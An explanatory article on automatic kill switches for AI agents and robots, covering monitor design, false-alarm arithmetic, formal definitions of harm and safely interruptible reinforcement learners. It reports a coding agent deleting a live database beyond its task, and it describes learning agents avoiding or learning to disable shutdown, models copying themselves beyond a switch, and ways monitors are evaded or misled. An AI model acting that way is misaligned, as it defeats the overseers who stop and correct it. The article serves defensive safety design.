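# Automatic kill switches for AI systems: shutdown on leaving a permitted area or harming people

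## What an automatic kill switch is and what it guards against

An automatic kill switch for an AI system is a mechanism outside the system that stops it when a set condition is met, without a human decision. The condition might be that a robot has left the building where it works, that a program has opened files outside its task, or that a person is being hurt. Steam turbines had devices of this kind long before they were considered for AI. Interest in kill switches for AI grew quickly in 2026, after AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face, so much of the recent writing is about software agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by running code and using tools, accounts and networks.

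Definitions in that writing differ on how early the switch must act. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* describes a mechanism that shuts an agent down "before it can do more damage". *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), a paper that introduces a benchmark for such switches, requires the switch to halt the task in progress before any harmful action completes. A switch that stops an agent after it deletes one file could meet the first definition but not the second, which requires the switch to act between the start of an action and its effect. For some actions, that interval is very short.

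### Sensor, rule and actuator

Every automatic kill switch has three parts. A sensor measures something about the system or its surroundings, a rule compares the measurement with a limit, and an actuator stops the system if the limit is passed. Passing the limit is called the trigger, and each activation of the switch is called a trip. *Steam Turbine Overspeed Protection Systems*, a white paper from the insurer AEGIS, defines turbine protection in much the same way, as all the equipment that detects when a turbine starts to run too fast and automatically shuts it down.

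In software, the same arrangement is a loop. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) describes one version that uses a monitor, a program that reads an agent's actions and determines whether to raise an alarm. As the agent acts, the monitor adds each event to a running record and checks the record against every safety property on a list. If the agent has violated a property, the monitor pauses it, rolls back its work or escalates the matter to a person, and logs the violation. If the result is inconclusive, the monitor increments a counter. Only the pause makes this loop a kill switch, since escalation returns the decision to a human.

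The monitor in that design reads from a log that accepts new entries and exposes any tampering with old ones. From this, the paper infers that the monitor has a complete and trustworthy record of the agent's behaviour. But the log covers only actions that pass through the platform keeping it, so the monitor has no record of anything the agent does elsewhere.

The switch also has to be separate from the system it stops. In a guide for businesses, TechTarget places it in a separate control plane outside the model's reasoning loop, so that the agent cannot override or disable it. TechTarget adds that an agent that can ignore a shutdown command will do so, but it argues this from logic and cites no experiment. Even without that claim, separation is justified because a fault that corrupts the agent could also corrupt a built-in switch, and anyone who took over the agent would control the switch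 too.

### Buttons, heartbeats and corrections

Some products that companies sell as AI kill switches are emergency buttons. The security company CrowdStrike has a product named AI Kill Switch, which an authorised administrator triggers, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike launches 'AI kill switch' it claims can stop rogue agents*. A button supplies the actuator but leaves the sensing and deciding to people. Ariel Parnes of Mitiga, another security company, told Cybernews in *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* that "a brake doesn't tell you when to press it". He thinks the hard part is knowing in time which agent to stop.

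Speed is the main reason to automate those two parts. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the live database and backups of PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car-rental firms (OECD, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, 2026). Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a procedure that OpenAI adopted after the Hugging Face breach, in which sensing is automatic but people still make the decision. An AI monitor alerts staff when an agent seems to be doing something dangerous, and they must pause the activity unless they identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. The company's stated goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues".

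A system with a heartbeat signal shuts down when a regular "keep running" message fails to arrive. *Dead-switches as AI safety tools*, a forum post, describes a simple version in which a mechanical timer cuts power to a cluster of AI processors unless a human operator resets it. The post contrasts this with a tripwire, which waits for a specific red flag and may never fire. The designer of a heartbeat doesn't have to define misbehaviour. But with a weekly reset, one of the post's examples, a system could run out of control for days before losing power. A heartbeat also offers no protection against harm that the operator fails to notice, because the operator keeps resetting the timer. The two designs can work together. TechTarget recommends that an agent enter a locked or limited mode whenever the network link to its kill switch fails, which amounts to a heartbeat protecting the switch.

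Other devices correct behaviour and let the system carry on. The code-hosting company GitHub runs its coding agent behind a firewall. When the firewall blocks a request to an address off the approved list, the agent attaches a warning to its proposed changes, as GitHub (2025) explains, and does not shut down. The security company Check Point wants to go further, according to ETN's *Tekoälyagentin tappokytkin on vasta viimeinen keino*, with a safeguard that checks each planned action against the original task, blocks dangerous ones and offers a safe alternative. The kill switch would be a last resort. In Check Point's own laboratory trials, which did not test a commercial product, offering an alternative prevented attacks about as well as blocking did, and agents finished their work almost as often as they did with no safeguard. Still, a shutdown does also halt useful work, such as a half-finished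 software migration.

### The word "governor"

"Governor" can mean a device that corrects or a device that stops. Christiaan Huygens invented the centrifugal governor in the seventeenth century for windmills and water wheels, and James Watt adapted it to the steam engine in 1788. It corrects the engine's speed without stopping it, using weights that spin with the engine. As the engine speeds up, the weights swing outward and reduce the supply of steam through a linkage; as it slows, they drop back and let more in.

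A second device stops the machine. According to the *Power Generation Handbook*, a steam turbine's governing system guards against excessive speed, and a separate overspeed trip acts if that system malfunctions. Turbomachinery Magazine's *How steam turbine protection system works* (2013) notes that people often confuse protection with control, although the two systems are entirely separate. It describes a trip that shuts the turbine down at 10 percent above its maximum continuous speed, a margin that leaves ordinary variation to the governor. Engineers also use the word "governor" for the trip itself. IHRDC's glossary entry *overspeed governor* defines a device that trips the turbine valves and cuts off the steam. A kill switch for an AI system corresponds to this trip, while the corrective devices correspond to Watt's regulator.

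The roboticist Ronald Arkin borrowed the word "governor" from Watt for armed robots. Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009), in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, designed a component that sits between the software proposing an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. It turns the robot's perceptions into logical statements, such as that the target is close to a cultural landmark, and checks them against prohibitions drawn from the laws of war. If none applies, it checks whether the rules of engagement oblige the robot to fire, and blocks the shot if they don't. In the prototype, which ran in simulation, the robot then resumed its mission. The design has a sensor and a rule, but its actuator blocks only a single action, so it is a corrective device that permits attacks under very strict conditions.

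Fiction comes closer in one respect, because it includes a true area trigger. The narrator of *All Systems Red* (2017), by Martha Wells, is a security android, part machine and part human tissue, that calls itself Murderbot and has hacked the "governor module" its owners installed. In *Enforcing Machine Ethics*, a study of the series, Slocombe and Dennis (2021) pick out a passage in which the android had to stay within a hundred metres of a client "or it would fry me". The permitted area is therefore a circle that moves with the client. But the module mostly punishes or inhibits particular acts and leaves the android running. It is also inside the android's head, and the android worked out the module's codes from a company download.

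Slocombe and Dennis also point out a gap in the module's coverage. In a sequel, an android with a working module cannot kill its owner, but it can ask another android for help that might lead to the owner's death. They explain that real designers still favour a separate governor because it can stay simple and predictable enough to analyse while the system it governs grows complex.

### A warehouse robot and a coding agent

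For example, a robot that carries pallets may be allowed to drive in only one hall of a warehouse. If the designers draw this permitted area on a map and enforce it by position sensing, it is a geofence. The robot leaves the area when any part of it crosses the line at a doorway. It harms someone when it strikes them, pins them against a rack or drops a load on them. Contact is easy to measure, but the injury may already have happened by then, so a designer would more likely have the switch trigger when the moving robot and a person are closer than a minimum distance. When triggered, the switch cuts power to the wheels, applies the brakes and keeps the load where it is.

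For a software agent that fixes bugs in one code repository, where a team keeps a program and its history, the permitted area is a list of files, accounts, tools and network addresses. The agent leaves this area if it opens another repository, uses a password that nobody issued to it, or contacts an address that is not on the list. GitHub's agent is a real example of an agent with such limits. It can access only the repository in which it is proposing changes, and it can add code only to branches with a reserved prefix in their names, according to Microsoft's *Responsible use of GitHub Copilot coding agent on GitHub.com*.

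A software agent has no body, but it could still cause harm. It could leak private code or other sensitive information, a risk that GitHub names in its firewall documentation, or destroy records that other people depend on. When the switch trips, it ends the agent's process, withdraws its credentials and cuts its network connection. Ending the process alone might not be enough, because a restarted agent with valid credentials could resume its work.

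Whether an automatic kill switch could have prevented the PocketOS deletion depends on how the agent's permitted area was defined. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports founder Jeremy Crane's account that the agent erased the database and its backups in a single call to the firm's cloud provider, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. The error began in staging, a test version of the service, and access tokens with broad permissions let the agent reach live storage, according to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*. A switch that used the tokens' permissions as the boundary would not have tripped, because they allowed this access. The agent did go beyond its task when it addressed live storage, but a switch that used the task as the boundary would have had to inspect the call before it went out, because stopping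 the agent afterwards would have saved nothing.

### Dangers inside and outside its reach

Four kinds of trouble can carry either system over its limits:

- Malfunction. The robot's position sensor drifts and it drives through a doorway, or the agent falls into a loop and repeats the same costly request.
- A badly specified goal. A robot whose designers scored it on pallets moved per hour takes a shortcut through the next hall. Check Point considers the software equivalent far more common than hostile takeover: an agent meets an obstacle and, to finish its task, uses a tool it should not touch, deletes files or takes data from an unauthorised source. ETN reports no figures for that comparison.
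- Takeover by an outsider, who might plant malicious instructions in text that the agent reads. Here Check Point does want an immediate automatic stop, since people cannot react at machine speed.
- Deliberate misbehaviour, in which the system pursues ends that its operators did not intend and would not accept. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic, Axios reports, have warned that systems of this sort could end up destroying humanity.

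A boundary trigger responds to all of these causes in the same way because it measures only where the system is, so nobody has to diagnose the cause before the system is stopped. The trigger is more reliable for some causes than others, however. A fault such as a worn position sensor involves no attempt to avoid the switch, whereas an intruder, or a system with a goal that shutdown would frustrate, might look for a way around it.

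A system can cause harm without crossing any boundary that would trigger a kill switch. A robot may stay in its own hall and work in the approved manner and at the approved speed, yet stack pallets so badly that they fall on someone an hour later. An agent may write a security flaw into a repository it has permission to edit. GitHub lists that risk for its own agent and addresses it with security checks and a second review of the code, neither of which depends on stopping the agent.

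Stopping an AI system also does not undo what it has already done. The Gulf News opinion piece *AI's kill switch* gives the example of an agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. The instruction may remain in effect after the agent is halted. Records that the agent has altered stay altered until someone repairs them.

A kill switch also leaves copies elsewhere running. When a switch shuts down one robot, the rest of the fleet keeps working with the same fault. Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so "There's no single plug to pull," as Axios puts it. A commenter on *Dead-switches as AI safety tools* argues that a physical switch works only while the model stays on equipment that has one, so the switch's designers must also prevent the model from copying itself elsewhere and from persuading people to copy it.

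### False trips, missed trips and the safe state

A false trip is an activation when nothing harmful was happening, such as a halt because a plastic sheet blew past a robot's sensor. A missed trip is a failure to activate when something harmful was happening. Tightening the limit generally reduces missed trips but causes more false ones, and where real harm is rare, false trips can easily outnumber correct ones. Check Point warns in ETN that users may start working around a safeguard that interrupts them too readily, in which case too many false trips lead to missed ones.

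Stopping a system can itself do damage, so every kill switch needs a safe state, which is the condition it leaves the system in. The *Power Generation Handbook* describes this state for a turbine as closed steam valves and a disconnected generator. A pallet robot that freezes while holding its load is safe in an empty aisle, but much less safe if it is blocking a fire exit or resting on someone's foot. A coding agent that halts halfway through rewriting a database may leave the database unusable, so TechTarget suggests reverting the agent's changes to a known safe state before work resumes. IT Brew points out that shutting down an AI model could also disrupt any critical service that relies on it.

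## Deciding what counts as unusual or harmful

The designers of a kill switch have to choose what it measures and at what point it trips. The trigger can be a fixed boundary, a limit on a measured quantity, a statistical distance from past behaviour, or a model that evaluates each action. None of these can detect a harm that hasn't happened yet, so each relies on something that tends to accompany harm. The match is never exact, so the switch sometimes trips unnecessarily or fails to trip when it should.

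### Four kinds of trigger

The simplest trigger is a fixed boundary, such as the coding agent's list of permitted files, accounts, tools and addresses. It needs no record of past behaviour, uses almost no computing power and responds the same way every time, but it misses every harm that happens within the boundary. Most of the work is in writing the list and keeping it current. For example, if a software library moves to a new address, an agent that needs it will trip the switch.

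A designer can also list what is forbidden and permit everything else. Security engineers call this signature detection when they use it to find network intruders. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) reports that it finds known attacks quickly but has difficulty with new ones, and that the list needs frequent updates. In one evaluation that Axelsson reviews, run for the US defence research agency DARPA, detection rates fell sharply when the attacks were new. A list of permitted actions would stop a new attack that fell outside it, but it would also stop new legitimate work.

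A limit on a measured quantity suits harms that come from excess, such as too much speed, force or spending. The turbine's overspeed trip is an example. Such a limit works whatever the cause of the excess, provided the excess shows up in the quantity the designer chose to measure. It misses any harm done in the margin between normal use and the limit. If a switch trips when an agent deletes more than 100 records a minute, an agent that deletes 99 a minute will remove more than 140,000 in a day without tripping it. The choice of quantity also matters. A limit on the number of calls would not have stopped the PocketOS deletion, which took only one call. A limit on the amount of data erased would have worked only if the switch had calculated the amount in advance.

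A switch triggered by statistical distance first records normal behaviour, then trips when behaviour departs far from that record. Walter Shewhart developed an early version for factories at Bell Labs in the 1920s. His control chart plots a measurement over time and flags readings beyond set limits, commonly three standard deviations from the average (a standard deviation measures how widely readings usually spread). The equivalent in computer security is anomaly detection. Axelsson says it may catch new attacks, as well as abuses of legitimate privileges that are hard to write into a policy. But it tends to use a lot of computing power, and an attacker may be able to train it to treat his activities as normal. A new agent also has no past behaviour to compare with, and an update to the agent can make the old record useless.

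The last option is a second AI model that reads each proposed action, with some context, and judges whether it would do harm. Of the four triggers, only this one can respond to what an action means. For example, a model that knows which database a delete command will reach can distinguish a routine deletion on a test database from a disastrous one on a live database. But the model can misunderstand the situation or accept a false explanation written by the agent or an outsider. If it shares training data with the agent, it may overlook the same harms. It also adds processing time, about 28 hours for a million actions at a tenth of a second per judgement.

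Early researchers in intrusion detection suggested combining signatures with anomaly detection, and a kill switch can also combine triggers. A switch that any one trigger can trip will miss less harm but stop more harmless work than one that requires two.

### Unusual behaviour is often harmless

If a system shuts down whenever it behaves unusually, the designer doesn't have to define harm, but the switch will stop a lot of harmless behaviour and miss a lot of harm that looks ordinary.

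Sometimes people use an AI system because it might do something new. A coding agent asked to speed up a slow program may find that the best fix is to delete 4,000 unneeded lines. If it has never deleted more than 50 lines before, a statistical trigger will stop it before it finishes. Tightening such a trigger pushes the agent towards repeating old solutions.

Circumstances can also change while the system keeps behaving well. An agent that maintains a company's servers might normally log in to five machines a day. During an outage, it might correctly log in to 60 machines in an hour, at three in the morning. Its behaviour would be furthest from normal when the company most needed the agent. The designer could record its behaviour during outages separately, but outages are rare, so there would be little data.

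The opposite problem is harm done through ordinary actions. A payment to a fraudster can have the same size, format and time of day as a payment to a supplier. An intruder with a stolen password may do nothing that the password's owner wouldn't do. A trigger that compares a system with its own past also misses behaviour that has been bad since the first day, because that behaviour is part of the record. It won't stop a robot that has always driven too close to people, and might even trip when somebody corrects the fault.

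Some harmful plans consist entirely of steps that are harmless on their own. Suppose an agent reads a customer table that it has permission to read, saves the contents as a file, copies the file to a folder in the company's shared storage and then creates a public link to that folder. It may have done each of these things many times before, but together they publish the customers' data. A model that checks each action separately could approve all four, so it would have to read the whole sequence. Even then, the purpose may become clear only at the last step, which leaves very little time to stop the agent. The designer also has to decide how far back the model should read, because a longer history takes more computation to process and contains more harmless actions that happen to resemble a harmful plan.

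### When harm is rare, most alarms are false

Even a trigger that tracks harm closely runs into a problem of numbers. Suppose a group of agents takes 1,000,000 actions a day and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor detects 99 percent of harmful actions and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of harmless ones. It will raise 9.9 correct alarms on an average day. It will also raise about 1,000 false ones, because there are 999,990 harmless actions. The share of alarms that are real is

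9.9 / (9.9 + 1,000) = about 1 percent.

This result surprises people because 99 percent and 0.1 percent both sound like good scores. The error of ignoring how rare an event is is called the base-rate fallacy. Better detection would hardly help, because a monitor that caught all 10 harmful actions would add only one correct alarm every ten days. To make half the alarms real, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about 1 in 100,000.

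Axelsson worked through this problem for a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day. He assumed two intrusions a day, each affecting 10 records. With perfect detection and a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66 percent of alarms would be real. At a more realistic detection rate of 70 percent, the figure falls only to 58 percent. When he counts in blocks of 10 records and lets the false-alarm rate rise to 1 in 1,000, it drops to about 2 percent, "by which time no one will care less when the alarm goes off". He acknowledges that his assumptions about the number of intrusions were educated guesses. The anomaly detectors in the studies he reviewed had false-alarm rates far above what he required, while some signature detectors came close. Those studies date from the 1990s and can't be used to judge current monitors, but the arithmetic applies to any monitor,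 including those whose error rates researchers have since measured on software agents.

Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore alarms. An automatic kill switch acts on every alarm, so each false one stops some work. If each action has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a false alarm, and the chances are independent, a task of 500 actions has a 0.999^500, or about 61 percent, chance of finishing without one. The switch would therefore wrongly stop about 39 percent of such tasks. Reducing this to 1 percent would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 50,000 actions.

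In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent. An unusual but legitimate task may cause dozens while a routine one causes none. At the same average rate, fewer tasks would stop than if alarms were independent, but the same kinds of task would stop repeatedly, and these might well be the new and difficult ones.

One remedy is to send each alarm to a second monitor. If that monitor also detects 99 percent of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless ones, the 1,010 or so daily alarms fall to about 10 false ones and 9.8 real ones, so about half are real. This works only if the two monitors make different mistakes. If a strange file name causes both to err, the second check adds delay and has little benefit.

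The unusual-behaviour trigger does much worse on the same numbers. Suppose half of the harmful actions look unusual, along with 1 percent of the harmless ones. The switch then trips about 10,000 times a day to catch five harmful actions, so only 1 trip in 2,000 is correct.

### Where to set the threshold

A low share of real alarms doesn't by itself show that a switch trips too easily. It depends on what a false trip costs and what a correct one saves. Let p be the probability that an action is harmful, given everything the switch has measured. Let C be the cost of a false trip, and let H be the harm that a correct trip averts. If the switch trips, it wastes C whenever the action was harmless, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C. If it holds off, it allows H whenever the action was harmful, so the expected cost is p × H. Tripping is the cheaper choice when

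p × H > (1 − p) × C, which rearranges to p > C / (C + H).

Suppose a false trip wastes $100 of work. If a correct trip saves $900, the switch should act when the probability of harm exceeds 10 percent. If it saves $99,900, the threshold falls to 0.1 percent. In the example of a million actions a day, where about 1 percent of alarms are real, acting on every alarm makes sense if the average harm averted is at least 101 times the cost of a false trip. A company might accept those odds for a command that could erase its live database, but it shouldn't for an agent that corrects spelling. This is a reason to give different actions different thresholds, even within one task.

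H counts only the harm that tripping the switch prevents, so it is close to zero once a database is gone. The threshold then rises towards 100 percent, so there is little reason to trip the switch for a harm it is too slow to prevent. C includes any damage that stopping causes, and it might exceed H for a robot holding a heavy load over a walkway.

The rule is only as good as its estimate of p. A monitor's suspicion score of 0.9 means a 90 percent probability of harm only if about 90 of every 100 actions with that score turn out to be harmful. This is harder to check for extreme harms. If H is a million times C, the threshold is about one in a million, and a test on a few thousand examples can't show whether the monitor can tell a probability of one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. For harms of that size, a fixed boundary that rules out the action is likely to be more practical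 than a calculation.

### Quick detection against false alarms

A designer could also let the switch gather more evidence before it acts. According to *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, acting on every signal in network security is costly when hackers are rare, but ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. The paper studies "waiting-time policies" as a response. Waiting reduces false alarms, but a system that is doing harm continues in the meantime.

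The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, makes this exchange precise. E. S. Page of the University of Cambridge published it in 1954 for detecting small, lasting changes in a process. It keeps a running total S of how far recent readings have exceeded the normal level. After each new reading x, the total becomes

S = max(0, previous S + x − m − k),

where m is the normal average and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. The switch trips when S passes a limit h. Because the total can't fall below zero, a long quiet period doesn't build up credit that a later fault could use.

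Suppose an agent normally makes 20 database requests a minute, with a standard deviation of 4, and a fault raises the average to 24. The designer sets the allowance at 2, half the rise, and the limit at 20. Readings of 25, 21 and 27 then move the total from zero to 3, 2 and 7. The total climbs by about 2 a minute during the fault, so the switch trips after about 10 minutes. A control chart that trips on any single reading above 32, three standard deviations above the normal average, would take about 44 minutes to catch the same fault.

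If the readings are independent and follow a bell curve, the CUSUM also gives fewer false trips in this example, about one every 16 hours compared with one every 12. Raising the limit from 20 to 32 reduces false trips to about one every 13 days, while the average delay rises only from 10 minutes to 16. The delay grows roughly in proportion to the limit because a fault pushes the total up at a steady rate. Without a fault, the total tends to fall back, so only a long run of chance high readings can raise it to the limit, and the wait for such a run grows exponentially with the limit.

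The agent makes about 144 extra requests in those six minutes, and whether that matters depends on what each request does. A CUSUM adds up excesses over time, so it offers no protection against a single destructive call. The simple chart detects a large, sudden jump just as quickly as a CUSUM. An agent whose excess stays below the allowance will seldom trip the switch, however long it continues.

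A designer could feed the test a monitor's suspicion scores instead of counts, so that several mildly suspicious steps together would trip a switch that no single step could. This can catch a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps, but only if each step raises the score at least a little.

### Defining harm

Nobody has yet defined the H in the threshold rule. The definition matters to anyone writing a shutdown trigger into a bill, as well as to engineers. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act, and quotes the European Commission's report that stakeholders wanted a definition.

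The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm is comparative: an action harms a person if that person would have been better off without it. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise (a counterfactual), which no sensor can record. In 2022, two groups of researchers expressed versions of this idea mathematically using causal models, which are sets of equations describing how some things in the world determine others. With such a model, one can change the action, keep the background circumstances the same and calculate what would have happened.

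For Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, the comparison is with a default action, such as giving a patient no treatment. If U is how good an outcome is for the person, the harm is the expected value of

max(0, U of the default outcome − U of the actual outcome).

The maximum keeps benefits in some cases from cancelling harms in others. The main example has two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60 percent and does nothing for the rest, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80 percent and kills 20 percent. Both leave 80 percent of patients alive, so a trigger that counted deaths would treat both the same. But treatment 1 kills nobody, so its harm is zero. Half of those killed by treatment 2 would otherwise have survived, so its harm is 10 percent.

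Beckers and colleagues compare the outcome with a default utility, the level of well-being a person can reasonably expect. An action harms someone if the outcome falls below this level and if the action, rather than some available alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one. When they test for causation, they may hold some facts fixed while changing the action, which helps when two causes compete. Suppose one agent deletes a table moments before a second agent would have deleted it. The table would have been lost anyway, so by a simple comparison the first agent did no harm. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the second agent deleted nothing, so the first agent's deletion counts as harm. Richens and colleagues can reach the same verdict by considering only the direct effect of the first agent's action, but the modeller has to decide when to do that.

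Beckers, Chockler and Halpern extended their definition to amounts of harm in *Quantifying Harm* (2022) and applied it to the two treatments. They take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative. Treatment 2 harms the 20 percent of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16 percent, because 20 percent of its patients die and treatment 2 would have saved four-fifths of them. A switch that tripped at an expected harm of 15 percent would stop both treatments under this definition and neither under the other.

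### Omissions, surgery and delayed harm

In most cases, whether an omission counts as harm depends on the choice of default. If Alice keeps a set of golf clubs that she might have given to Bob, Bob is worse off than he could have been, yet few people would call this harm. Both groups reach the same conclusion by setting the default at Bob having no clubs. If Alice is a shop assistant and Bob has already paid, the default changes and she harms him by keeping the clubs. Richens and colleagues treat medical omissions in the same way. A doctor who fails to give a standard treatment may harm the patient, while a passer-by with no duty of care does not.

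Richens and colleagues also argue that the definition used by Beckers and colleagues counts too many omissions as harm. In their example, a soldier is drowning and an officer on the bank must decide whether to swim out. If he tries, one sniper will shoot the soldier, and if he stays, another will. He stays, and the soldier dies. The definition allows one to hold fixed the fact that the first sniper didn't fire. The officer's decision then counts as harming the soldier, although neither choice could have saved him. Beckers and colleagues object in turn with the case of a doctor who prescribes the standard medicine to a patient who turns out to have a severe and rare allergy. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor took the default action, so the harm is zero by definition. Richens and colleagues answer that asking whether the doctor harmed the patient implies a comparison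 with no treatment. This is reasonable, but it means that a person has to interpret each question before applying the formula.

Omissions are even harder to handle with a kill switch, because stopping a system doesn't make it help. If a warehouse robot drives past an injured worker without raising an alarm, shutting it down doesn't help the worker. A trigger for omissions needs a different response, such as calling a person. Designers can also choose the wrong default to measure harm against. Beckers and colleagues object to "no treatment" as a default because a hospital that treated nobody would then count as harming nobody. Likewise, if designers measure harm against a world in which the AI system is switched off, shutdown is harmless by definition, even when patients or customers depend on the system.

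A surgeon's cut injures the patient to prevent something worse. Under the definition of Richens and colleagues, a successful operation that saves a life causes no harm overall if the default is no operation, but the same cut can be harmful if the default is a competent operation with a smaller wound. The closest case in Beckers and colleagues is a rescuer who breaks a drowning woman's arm while pulling her from a river. The rescue didn't harm her if the only alternative was to let her drown, but it did if the model includes a way of pulling her out unhurt and the default is an unbroken arm.

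They reach a more awkward result for a self-driving car that steers into a fence, injuring its driver, to avoid a worse collision. The car harms the driver, but not "strictly", since doing nothing would have been worse. The driver claims he could have avoided both crashes if the car had alerted him. If he is right about his driving, adding that option to the model makes the harm strict. The definition makes clear where the driver and the manufacturer disagree, but it doesn't settle who is right.

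This problem would arise in practice with a kill switch on a surgical robot. The switch's sensors would detect the wound immediately, but the patient would take weeks to recover. If the switch tripped on detecting the wound, the patient would be left injured without the benefit of the operation. The designer has to choose when to compare outcomes, and comparing them before the patient recovers would wrongly count surgery as harm.

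Delayed harm raises the same problem in reverse, because everything looks fine at first. A security flaw in a program may do nothing until someone exploits it months later. Later choices can also change how much good or harm an earlier action does. Beckers and colleagues discuss a patient who can take one pill on Monday and another on Tuesday. Taking both would cure him, taking only the first would partly cure him, and the second does nothing without the first. He takes only the first. They conclude that Monday's pill didn't harm him, since he would have been worse off without it. But on Monday nobody could have worked out the outcome without predicting what he would do on Tuesday.

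### Waiting for harm or predicting it

A kill switch that triggers only after harm has occurred is based on firm evidence, but it is too late to prevent that harm. It can still prevent further harm. If an agent is leaking a million customer records one at a time, for example, stopping it after the first protects the rest. Stopping a robot after it has struck someone fatally doesn't help that person, so robot engineers tend to rely on limits on force and distance instead.

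A trigger that predicts harm can act before the harm occurs, but errors in the prediction cause false or missed trips. Both mathematical definitions allow prediction in principle, by averaging the harm over the possible outcomes of an action. Richens and colleagues did this for aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, using a model fitted to data from randomised trials. They found that a dose slightly below the most effective one could reduce expected harm by 90 percent while losing only 2 percent of the treatment effect. This result depends on trial data that compare many doses, and nobody has run such trials on the ways an agent might alter a particular company's database.

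Prediction is also easier when the default is something people can observe. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (2024) considers software that helps human experts make predictions. The software does harm only where the expert would have been right without it, and the paper's method keeps the expected harm below a limit that the user chooses. The comparison is clear because experts can make the same kind of prediction unaided, and a prediction is either right or wrong. It is seldom as clear what would have happened without an agent that moves money or rewrites software.

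A predictor that works well can fail when circumstances change. Richens and colleagues prove that if a system pursues any goal defined only by its actions, their context and their outcomes, some change in circumstances will lead it to choose needlessly harmful actions, even after retraining. The proof assumes that the person affected cares to some degree about outcomes, which is nearly always true. The proof is about a system's goals, but a kill switch trigger trained only on past outcomes has the same weakness, because those outcomes don't show what would have happened if the system had acted differently.

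Computing time is another difficulty. Beckers and colleagues prove that deciding whether an action caused harm, under their definition, is intractable in general, meaning that the time needed is likely to grow exponentially with the number of variables. They expect most practical cases to be small enough to solve by checking every possibility. That may be true for a court or a hospital committee, but a switch that has to assess a command before it runs would need a very small model or a cruder definition.

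When a switch correctly predicts harm and stops the action, the harm never happens, so the log looks the same as it would after a false trip. People tend to find out about missed trips eventually, but false trips can go uncounted unless someone investigates each stop. To measure a predictor's errors, developers have to plant harmful actions in a test environment or let suspicious actions run where they can't hurt anyone.

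## How a learning system responds to being stopped

The calculations so far assume that the system behaves the same way however often the switch trips. A turbine does, but a system that learns from experience or plans ahead may change its behaviour because of the switch, for example by neglecting useful work near the boundary or trying to disable the switch. Researchers have worked out when this happens for several kinds of idealised agent.

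### The robot that learned to stay indoors

Orseau and Armstrong (2016), in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside, which its designers consider more important. The robot is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually favours the actions that bring more reward. But it rains half the time, and whenever rain catches the robot outside, a person shuts it down and carries it in, so it receives nothing. The average reward for a job outside is therefore 0.5, less than for sorting indoors, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

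Here the owner only loses some useful work to the interruptions. A robot that could disable the shutdown button could learn to do so for the same reason, since it would then earn a reward of 1 on every trip. An automatic switch can have these effects too. In Orseau and Armstrong's framework, either an operator's signal or a detector that finds the robot at the edge of a cliff can trigger a stop.

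"Safely Interruptible Agents" (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) defines an agent as safely interruptible if interruptions during training don't change what it finally learns, which is to choose the actions that would be best if nobody interrupted it again. To make this possible, the paper treats a stop as a temporary override of the agent's choices. At each step, an "interruption policy" chooses the action with probability θ × I, and otherwise the agent chooses. I is the probability that the situation calls for a stop, and θ caps how reliably the stop takes effect.

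The cap is needed because the agent has to explore. If a switch always stops a robot at the same doorway, the robot can't learn what would be best to do beyond it. So θ has to start below 1 and rise towards it. One schedule in the paper sets θ to 1 − c/√n, where n is the number of visits to a situation and c is a constant no greater than 1. With c = 1, the stop works 90 percent of the time on the hundredth visit and 99 percent on the ten-thousandth. That failure rate is too high for a switch that protects people, so this kind of training should be done in a simulator.

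### Why Q-learning has the property and Sarsa lacks it

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard reinforcement learning algorithms. Both keep a table of estimates, written Q, of how much reward the agent can expect if it takes a given action in a given situation. After each step, they move the relevant estimate part of the way towards a target. In Q-learning, the target is

reward received + γ × (the highest Q available in the next situation).

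In Sarsa, it is

reward received + γ × (the Q of the action that actually came next).

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. It can be ignored for the warehouse robot if each trip is treated as a short, separate exercise. The two algorithms then learn as follows:

1. On dry trips, the robot carries a box and receives 1, so the estimate for "carry" when outside rises to 1.
2. On wet trips, the override makes the robot stop, and it receives nothing. The estimate for "stop" settles at 0. The estimate for "carry" doesn't change, because the robot carried nothing.
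3. Walking outside earns nothing in itself, so the estimate for "go outside" depends on what follows. Q-learning uses the best estimate available there, which is 1 even when it rains. Sarsa uses the action that really followed, which is "carry" half the time and "stop" half the time, so its estimate settles at 0.5.
4. Sorting boxes is worth 0.6. The Q-learning robot therefore goes outside and the Sarsa robot stays in.

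The Q-learning robot earns less reward than it could, because it keeps going out and being stopped. But it does the job its designers wanted and has not learned any reason to interfere with the switch. Sarsa needs only a small repair, and Orseau and Armstrong call the repaired version Safe-Sarsa. When the switch overrides the agent, Safe-Sarsa calculates its learning target using an action drawn from the agent's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) instead of the forced one.

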